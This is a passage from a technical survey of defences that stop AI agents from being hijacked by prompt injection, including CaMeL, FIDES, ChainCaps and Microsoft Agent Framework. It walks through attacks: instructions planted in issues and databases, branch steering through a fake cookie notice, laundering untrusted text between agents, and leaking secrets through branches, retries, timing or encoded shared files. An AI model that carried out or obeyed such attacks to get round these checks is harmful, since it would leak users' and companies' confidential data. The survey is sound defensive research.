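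Policies account for much of the rest. CaMeL blocked a program in at least 17 of the 97 tasks even though there was no attack. Some of these refusals may be correct. Garby and colleagues cite a finding from work on TypeGuard, a related system, that many AgentDojo tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow. TypeGuard completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. The benchmark counts blocked actions as failures, but a real user could approve some of them.

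### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan limits an email assistant only slightly, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on a stranger's text. Bob's request fits this, since the user knows the steps and only the details are in the notes. But when a maintainer asks an agent to fix whatever the open issues describe, nobody can plan the fix before reading the issue.

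Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how fixed plans affect task completion with the policies turned off. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, with a coordinating agent that passes work to four specialised ones. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program carried on with the wrong data because it had been written in advance.

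*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that branches don't fully solve the problem, though they can cover the cases a planner foresees. An agent with a fixed plan can repeat the same failing call and never finish, and every branch that depends on outside data gives an attacker a way to influence what the agent does. The paper concludes that agents in changing environments need to revise their plans and policies as they work, and that doing so securely is the main difficulty.

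### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. By Nikolaou and colleagues' count, even AgentDojo's four small simulations needed 28 security policies for tools that change something, and rules for labelling the output of 46 other tools. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest writing shared rules once in a language designed for access policies.

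They also propose matching the check to the risk of each action. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check of the data's source, moving the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and sending email outside the company would need the full policy check and a stronger form of approval. This should reduce approval prompts, though the user would still have to judge the riskiest actions.

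Those prompts can be hard to answer well. The interpreter shows the user the same question about an address from the meeting notes whether the address is Bob's or an attacker's, so the user has to notice the difference. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved many unsafe requests even when the prompts were detailed. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is still nervous about any system that asks users to think about security policies. He hopes for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

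Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planner can write explicit policy exceptions into its program. When the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner marks the payment details from that file as acceptable. It does this before any untrusted text arrives, so an injection can't create the exception. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task that told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, where labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

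CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, finds policy violations earlier. CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at its last step after using many tokens and changing records. CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, and a model checker, a program that searches all such paths, looks for one that breaks a rule. One rule is

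$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again, before any tool has run.

The method can also check rules about the whole task, such as one requiring an agent to close or hand off every incident ticket it opens. In a simulated security centre, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT doesn't replace CaMeL, because it can't determine in advance who may read a particular file.

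### Leaks through branches, errors and timing

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. In the following version of an example from Garby and colleagues, `balance` is private:

```
rich = True
poor = True
if balance > 10000:
    poor = False
if poor:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(to="outsider", body="hello")
```

The email goes out only if the balance exceeds 10,000. CaMeL would block the email if it depended directly on `balance`. Here the final condition depends on `rich`, and the interpreter updates a variable's label only when it runs a line that changes the variable. With a high balance, it skips the line `rich = False`, so `rich` never receives a private label, the policy allows the email, and the outsider learns one bit about the balance.

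CaMeL can also leak data through retries. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner generate another. If a policy blocks or allows a call depending on a secret, each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks. If the number of times a program requests a web page equals a secret number, the site's owner can learn the secret by counting the requests. A secret can also leak through an error that occurs only for certain values, or through a delay whose length depends on the secret. They suggest limiting or combining repeated requests, making errors look the same as successes, and making operations take a fixed amount of time. They would also turn on CaMeL's strict mode for loops that depend on a secret, so that the interpreter blocks risky calls inside the loop or asks the user first.

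These leaks occur only if the planner writes a program that contains one, and an attacker who controls only emails and files can't ask it to, which limits the danger. But the planner could still write one by accident. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no proof that its label tracking is sound, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves call a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Randori runs on an interpreter that has a computer-checked proof of this kind, though the proof doesn't cover information revealed by whether a program finishes.

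### Agents that operate a computer screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that use a mouse and keyboard. Although such agents normally look at the screen before every click, a planner wrote the whole program in advance. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second call checks the description against the expected state, and the program takes the matching branch. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo.

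They tested this on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Their headline result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That is the share of the 109 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection that the protected agent solved at least once in five attempts. On the first attempt, it solved 28%. With a small open model, UI-TARS, the protected agent solved 29.0% of all tasks in three attempts, compared with 24.4% for the unprotected one. With one attempt, it solved 22.0%.

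The choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of model that looked at the screen, so better planners should improve them. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

Policies are hard to apply here because a call to `send_email` always sends email, but a click may close a window or buy something, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran the agent without policies and showed that an attacker could exploit this with an attack they call branch steering. Many of the programs included a routine step to close a cookie notice. The attacker placed an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the quarantined model reported its position. The program then clicked it as planned, which opened the attacker's site without violating control-flow integrity.

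Versions of the attack got past two defenses: comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to check the first. But an attacker can only misuse actions already in the program, so taking over a bank transfer would be much harder than redirecting a click on a cookie notice.

### Several agents, each with its own plan

Many products have one agent that passes work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

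The planners of the first two agents never saw the instruction. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner read the planted text as part of the request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

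Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends two things between agents: an instruction that must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of named values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter enforces the separation and keeps the values' labels. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models:

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
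|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without protection, so the test can't show any benefit from CaMeL for that model. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

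### Letting the plan change during the task

An agent can make its plan more flexible by calling the planner again at every step while hiding untrusted text from it. Foerster and colleagues tried this on the screen tasks by adapting FIDES, which also relies on labels. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved without protection, the step-by-step version solved 33% on the first attempt, compared with 42% for the single fixed program. After five attempts, the step-by-step version had solved 67% and the fixed program 65%. The step-by-step version used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent because the planner reread the full history at every step.

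Other systems let the planner read untrusted text and control what it can do afterwards. *SecureClaw* keeps the ordinary loop of calling a tool and reading the result. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 normal tasks, twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison, but some attacks succeeded. In Garby and colleagues' TACIT, the model can look at each result before writing more code, and a compiler rejects any code that could send classified data to the network. TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo. The one that succeeded was another case of quoted hotel reviews.

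AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, runs the agent normally but tests each tool call before allowing it, by rerunning the step with the commands in outside text weakened or removed. If the agent no longer makes the call, the text probably caused the call, so AttriGuard blocks it. With this defence, the agent completed about 3% fewer tasks and used twice as many tokens. AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, and He and colleagues don't claim a guarantee.

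Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text stopped 97 of the 144 banking attacks without any policy. An agent that replans after reading such text loses that protection. Garby and colleagues note that, with TACIT, the rules on where data may go then have to stop every attack.

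## FIDES and ChainCaps: labels that follow data to the write

An agent that decides its next step after reading a stranger's text has no fixed plan to protect it. Software can still control where the agent's data goes by labeling everything the agent reads and checking the labels before each write. The label check compares the audience of each write with what the agent has already read, which an ordinary access check does not do.

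### How labels combine

Take the levels public < internal < confidential. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter of their levels:

$$\text{level}(x \text{ with } y) = \max(\text{level}(x), \text{level}(y)).$$

A report that draws on a public job advertisement and a confidential salary file is therefore confidential.

It is harder to label what a language model writes, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context influenced a given sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did. The software therefore keeps one level $c$ for the whole context and raises it whenever the agent reads something more sensitive. If a read $r$ returns data at level $s(r)$, then

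$$c \leftarrow \max(c, s(r)).$$

Anything the model writes has level $c$. Before a write $w$, the software compares $c$ with $a(w)$, the highest level that everyone able to observe the write may see. It allows the write only if

$$c \le a(w).$$

An agent can then have tools for both confidential reads and external writes, because the software intervenes only when the agent attempts an external write after a confidential read. The software makes this comparison at each write, so nobody has to review pairs of tools.

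The software stores the label separately from the text, so an injected agent can't remove it by paraphrasing or encoding a secret. Those tricks defeated the filters that Rahman and Kim tested.

Besides confidentiality labels, which limit where data can go, most systems label data as trusted or untrusted to limit what a stranger's text can make the agent do. They treat any mixture of trusted and untrusted data as untrusted.

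### From a public issue to a salary file

Suppose a user asks an agent to handle a public issue. An attacker has planted an instruction in the issue to look up salaries and post them as a comment, and the agent obeys.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Public, trusted | Public, trusted | |
| The agent reads the issue | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted | Allowed |
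| The agent reads the salary file | Confidential, trusted | Confidential, untrusted | Allowed |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | | Confidential, untrusted | Refused, because confidential > public |

The software lets the agent read the salary file because the user might want an answer based on it. It blocks the comment regardless of content, even if the comment only thanks the person who reported the issue. The order of the two reads doesn't matter because the context ends up with the same label.

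The confidentiality check would not have stopped the agent from deleting the salary file if the issue had told it to, because deleting a file leaks nothing. A separate rule can block consequential actions, such as deletions and payments, whenever the context is untrusted.

If that rule applied to comments, it would also stop the agent from replying to any issue it had read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a tool send data out if either the context is trusted or every recipient may read the data. The agent can then reply to the issue as long as it hasn't opened the salary file. But an agent that has read only the salary file may post it publicly, on the assumption that its user wanted this. This policy stops attackers but allows accidental leaks like those in *MCPHunt*. Requiring both conditions would stop the accidental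 leaks too, but it would block more legitimate work.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data a confidentiality label and an integrity label. The integrity label shows whether the data is trusted. The confidentiality label can be a level or, as in CaMeL, a list of the people who may read it.

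With a single label for the context, one email from a stranger would block consequential actions for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email's text from the planner in a named variable, as CaMeL does, but only when the text has a stricter label than the context. The planner can therefore still see the email's trusted fields, such as a timestamp generated by the mail system.

The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model summarise it first. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it chooses each step after receiving the previous result. It can also open a variable and read the text, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and the policies then block some later actions.

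Some tasks need only a small fact from the hidden text. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event when an email requests a meeting, the planner's next step depends on whether the email contains that request. The quarantined model can answer this with a yes or no, and software restricts its output to those two answers. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model put the meeting's details into a second variable for the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause an unwanted event or change its details, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to search the mailbox.

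FIDES records the type of each answer in its label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text of any length.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They also tested an ordinary agent and one that hid every untrusted value and could never look inside. They ran all three with and without policies. The completion rates below are averages over AgentDojo's four simulated settings, with no attack under way:

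| Agent | Successful injections, no policies | Successful injections, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Hides all untrusted values | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The injection counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successful but that the researchers judged harmless or misclassified.

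FIDES completed eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies, but 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent. A stronger planner reduced the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

Some of the refusals were intended. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid when the file is untrusted. Other tasks failed because the planner made mistakes. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the planner still requested a list of all channels. This made its context untrusted and blocked the message it needed to send.

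The result of zero successful attacks depends partly on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where the benchmark would plant an injection. A real company has to decide which fields to trust without knowing where attackers will write.

In another banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid each payment's description but showed the amount, which it treated as trusted. The planner classified a payment as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. This broke no policy, but the sender chooses the amount, so a stranger could influence the decision.

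FIDES also stops only explicit flows, in which the data itself reaches the write. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would cover such clues, but it would effectively ban every public write after a confidential read. They also treated the agent's final answer to its user as harmless and checked only tool calls. But an answer can be an external write, as Copilot's leaks through images show, and the researchers acknowledge that the software must then check it too.

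### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these completion rates make labels look worse than they are. The comparisons use an unprotected agent that acts freely, but many real products ask the user before every consequential action. Labels can remove some of those requests because the software has to ask only when an action would break a policy.

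They tested this on AgentDojo with four agents, including their own, PRUDENTIA, which adds planning about labels to FIDES. The last column gives the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks each agent completed:

| Agent, using OpenAI's o3-mini | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
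| Ordinary, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

When approvals were available, the agents completed similar shares of the tasks. Labels save work when measured by the share of tasks an agent finishes alone, because an agent that finishes half is more useful than one that finishes a quarter.

PRUDENTIA gives the planner the policies so it can avoid actions that the software would refuse. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

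On a second benchmark, which uses copies of GitLab and Reddit, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The users in that benchmark only wanted to leave a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

The approval counts assume that a person approves every legitimate action and rejects every malicious one. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did not do this. Fewer approval requests may help people pay attention, but nobody tested that here.

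### ChainCaps: permissions that can only shrink

A level such as "confidential" doesn't specify which destinations are acceptable. A company may want to send salaries to its payroll provider but keep them off its intranet, and do the reverse with a staff handbook, so neither is restricted more strictly than the other.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, instead attach a budget to each value, meaning a list of the things an agent may still do with it. An entry in the list can be narrow, such as writing to one folder or sending to one web address. When a tool $t$ makes a new value $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the result keeps only the permissions that all the inputs have and that the tool may pass on:

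$$B(y) = P(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k),$$

where $B$ is a value's budget and $P(t)$ is the limit set for the tool.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that prepares a summary for managers. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches public figures on pay in the industry, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The user is allowed to do each of these things, but the company doesn't want its salaries in an outgoing message. Even without an attacker, data can lose its restrictions as it passes through a series of permitted tools, which the researchers call permission laundering.

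With budgets, the restriction survives the summary:

| Value | What the agent may still do with it |
|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Show it to the user |
| Public pay figures | Show them to the user, email them, post them on the web |
| Summary of both | Show it to the user |

ChainCaps lets the agent display the summary but blocks the email. Because each step can only remove permissions, no chain of tools can give the summary a permission that the salary spreadsheet lacked. Jiang and colleagues prove this, assuming that the initial budgets are correct, ChainCaps can track how the data moves, and nobody has authorised an exception.

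Ten possible destinations give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of permissions. If each value carried a single label, covering every combination would take 1,024 different labels, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries. FIDES's lists of readers can express many such combinations for people, and ChainCaps extends the idea to actions and places.

### How ChainCaps performed

ChainCaps runs as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, so neither has to change. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 56 attack tasks and 26 normal ones, running each three times per model. They counted an attack as successful if restricted data reached a destination outside its budget or was used to authorise one.

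| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with it | Normal tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

All five models completed every normal task without ChainCaps, so adding it lowered their completion rates by at most 4%. FIDES lowered completion far more on AgentDojo, but the two tests aren't comparable. Jiang and colleagues wrote their own normal tasks, chose ones that didn't violate the policies, and used manifests written by experts. A manifest is the file that sets the budgets for a tool's data and lists where the tool can send data.

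Most of the remaining attacks moved data in ways the proxy couldn't track, because it receives the request to run a command but can't monitor everything the command does. An agent could write a script containing the data and run it later, or pass data between programs inside a single shell command.

Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against ChainCaps and a defence they built themselves and called "Fides". Their "Fides" gave each value one simple label and had none of FIDES's hidden variables or policies on trust. ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the GPT-5.1 recordings, and "Fides" blocked 16.1%. The comparison supports budgets over simple labels, but it doesn't show that ChainCaps is better than FIDES.

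### One label for a session or one for each value

The context level in the salary trace is a session label, which is simple and hard to evade but applies to everything the agent writes. A label on each value can be more precise if the model never reads the value. If the software puts the salaries in a hidden variable before the agent replies to the public issue, the context stays public. The agent can then post a thank-you note, but the software refuses any comment that includes the variable.

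FIDES is designed to allow this, though in its tests the researchers hid only untrusted data and left confidential data in view. ChainCaps labels each value but also keeps a budget for the whole context, because it can't determine which words influenced the model. Once the model has read the salaries, ChainCaps therefore restricts the session much as a single label would. In a replay test, the share of attacks it blocked was 7 percentage points lower without this budget.

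The July 2026 system by Schneider and colleagues uses session labels throughout. It has four levels, with "restricted" above confidential, and a flag that forbids sending data outside the organisation. In one example, an agent reads public documents, queries employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The salary query succeeds and raises the session's label to confidential. The software then blocks the upload and ends the session, so the agent can't try another route.

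Their system also checks the tools' policies before the session starts. By default it rejects any set of tools rated at different levels, which blocks 79.2% of pairs of policies in their catalogue and 95.5% of sets of three. An agent with a public issue tracker and a confidential salary database could not start. A looser mode accepts mixed levels as long as no tool can send the data outside, and blocks 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of sets of three. Schneider and colleagues counted combinations of policies and didn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish.

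*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, which has only two levels, high and low. Developers or administrators assign these levels to tools, and a gateway in front of the MCP servers tracks the session's level. In Invariant's GitHub attack, the agent first reads a public issue, so the session becomes low. SAMOS then refuses the request to read a private repository, one step earlier than in the salary trace. The private text never enters the context, but the user also can't get a private answer that compares the issue with code in that repository.

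Labelling tools takes less work than labelling every document, but a single GitHub tool can read both public and private repositories, so one fixed label doesn't fit everything it returns. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the sensitivity level of the data it returns or splitting it into a public tool and a private one. If a prompt-injected model chooses between the two, the public tool must itself refuse to read private repositories. Schneider and colleagues look up each document's level when the agent opens it, which requires a catalogue of the documents. Ntousakis gives no measured results for SAMOS beyond the GitHub case.

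### When a session becomes too restricted

If labels can only become stricter, a long session eventually can't do much. The simplest remedy is to start a new session. Ntousakis suggests that an agent working with sensitive data could have a second agent look up public information in a separate session. Schneider and colleagues recommend dividing long jobs into short chains of tools, each with its own check.

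ChainCaps can reset its context budget between tasks. On a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, this reduced wrongful blocks from 45% to 20%. The reset is safe only if the old text also leaves the model's context. Otherwise, the agent could post salaries from an earlier task after the reset had removed their restriction.

Costa and colleagues also describe an approach that tries to identify which messages influenced the model's answer. The software generates the answer again using only those messages, then gives it their combined label. This can produce a less restrictive label without assuming that the model ignored the other messages.

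PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten chores that each require a consequential action, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email, including any injected instruction the user overlooked, which could then cause the same harm as one in a trusted document. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the endorsement prompts to later work, but suggest showing users where the data came from.

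### Wrong and missing labels

No rule for combining labels can correct a wrong one at the source. If someone marks the salary file as public, every later check will approve posting it. Jiang and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving ChainCaps manifests of different quality:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
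| Written without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages are rough because they could come from as few as 11 attacks. Still, the worst manifests let most attacks through and blocked half of the normal work.

The good result with a checklist suggests that ordinary developers can write adequate manifests with help. ChainCaps includes a program that checks for common mistakes, such as a permission covering every address or a data source with no budget. It also blocks unknown destinations by default, identifying them from words in the tools' names and descriptions. In the paper's tests, this method found every tool that could send data out but also flagged many that couldn't.

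In a large organisation, a tool's developers understand it best but may also have a reason to label it too loosely, because strict labels stop it from working. Schneider and colleagues therefore have the developers write the tool's policy, while a central security team defines the levels and sets minimum ratings. When the software blocks a chain, it reports which policy was responsible, so someone can check whether that policy is too strict. Schneider and colleagues accept that blocking will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, because a company can correct an overly strict policy but can't take back leaked data.

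### Who may lower a label

FIDES's restricted answers are one way to declassify a meeting date without releasing the rest of a confidential mailbox. If the mail stays in a hidden variable, a quarantined model can extract the date in a fixed format, and a policy can allow dates from that source to become public. An injection could still make the model choose a false date that encodes part of a secret, but a date within one year has only 365 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits. A four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits, so two such dates could reveal it. The policy would also need to limit how many dates the agent can post.

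A person can also approve a specific message. PRUDENTIA lets users endorse untrusted data but deliberately offers no equivalent for confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether private information may be sent out depends on the situation, so the user should decide on each call. For example, a user who approves sending the meeting date to a client hasn't approved posting it on a website.

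ChainCaps enforces a similar limit with a single-use signed token. The token covers one request and the specific data behind it, so an injected agent can't reuse it to send something else. The signature shows that someone with the signing key authorised the exception, but the company still has to decide who holds the key.

Schneider and colleagues give that authority to whoever owns the policy that blocked the action. The blocked developer can request a policy change but can't make it. This protects the data's owner from a hurried colleague, though it is slower than letting the user click "approve".

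### Secrets passed through shared files

Session labels have the same weakness as Meta's per-session rule, because one agent can save data where another can read it. If a shared file carries no label, reading it doesn't raise the second agent's session label, and the software lets that agent post the contents.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, address this for coding agents that share a workspace. Their software keeps a ledger with a label for every file. When an agent writes to a file, the file keeps its own label and adds the agent's. When another agent reads the file, that agent's session takes on the file's label. In one of their test cases, the first agent reads a secret and saves an encoded version in `notes.txt`. The second reads the notes and tries to send them to an approved website. The software blocks the request because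 the ledger still marks the notes as sensitive, even though the text no longer resembles the secret.

They compared three defences on 12 scripted attacks and 12 scripted normal jobs, each with five steps:

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Normal jobs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checks each action separately | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| One mark for anything untrusted or secret | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Separate labels for trust and sensitivity, with the ledger | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

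The single mark blocked so many jobs because most began with an issue, a crash log or other outside text. Once the agent had read that text, it could no longer edit code or run tests. With separate labels, the software can treat a public issue as untrusted without also treating it as secret.

Hegelich and colleagues also use an intermediate level of trust. Once the agent has turned an issue into a structured summary, it may edit files and run tests without network access, but it may not run arbitrary commands or contact other servers. Protection depends on these limits because a summary can still contain an injection. An injected agent could also put harmful code in a file for someone to run later. The researchers try to catch such code with separate checks.

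The system lowers a text's sensitivity only if the secret is redacted or the human operator explicitly grants a waiver. Cleaning up suspicious text, for example by removing invisible characters, never lowers it.

These results are weaker evidence than a test with live agents because the researchers wrote all 24 scripts and marked the points where labels should change. Even if the 12 normal jobs were a random sample, blocking none of them would be compatible with a true blocking rate as high as 26% for such jobs.

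### Labels in a shipped agent platform

Developers can already use such labels in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the framework now included FIDES as an experimental, opt-in feature. Agent Framework checks the labels itself before a tool runs, whereas GitHub's server, which attached similar labels that month, left enforcement to a separate service.

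Microsoft's example closely resembles the salary trace. An agent reads a public issue with a planted instruction, and its context becomes untrusted. It then reads a file of secret settings, and its context becomes private. When it tries to post the settings as a comment, the framework blocks the post because comments may contain only public data. The developer can instead have the framework ask the user for approval, showing the tool's name and the label that caused the block.

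By default, the framework also hides untrusted results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined model. This keeps the main model from reading the planted instruction, but it requires a second model call, and the agent has to work from summaries.

The example also shows how a coarse label can lead to unnecessary approvals. Microsoft gives the agent a file-reading tool so that it can quote relevant source code in its replies. But the tool marks every file as private, so the agent needs approval to comment after reading even a harmless file. Labelling each file separately would solve this, but it would be more work for the developer.

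A missing label is more dangerous, because the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who connects a salary database and forgets to label it gets no protection against the agent posting its contents. Microsoft is considering stricter defaults and has asked developers whether they would accept them. It also acknowledges that one untrusted issue restricts the rest of a run unless the developer removes that issue from the context, and that the approval prompts don't yet explain the labels fully.
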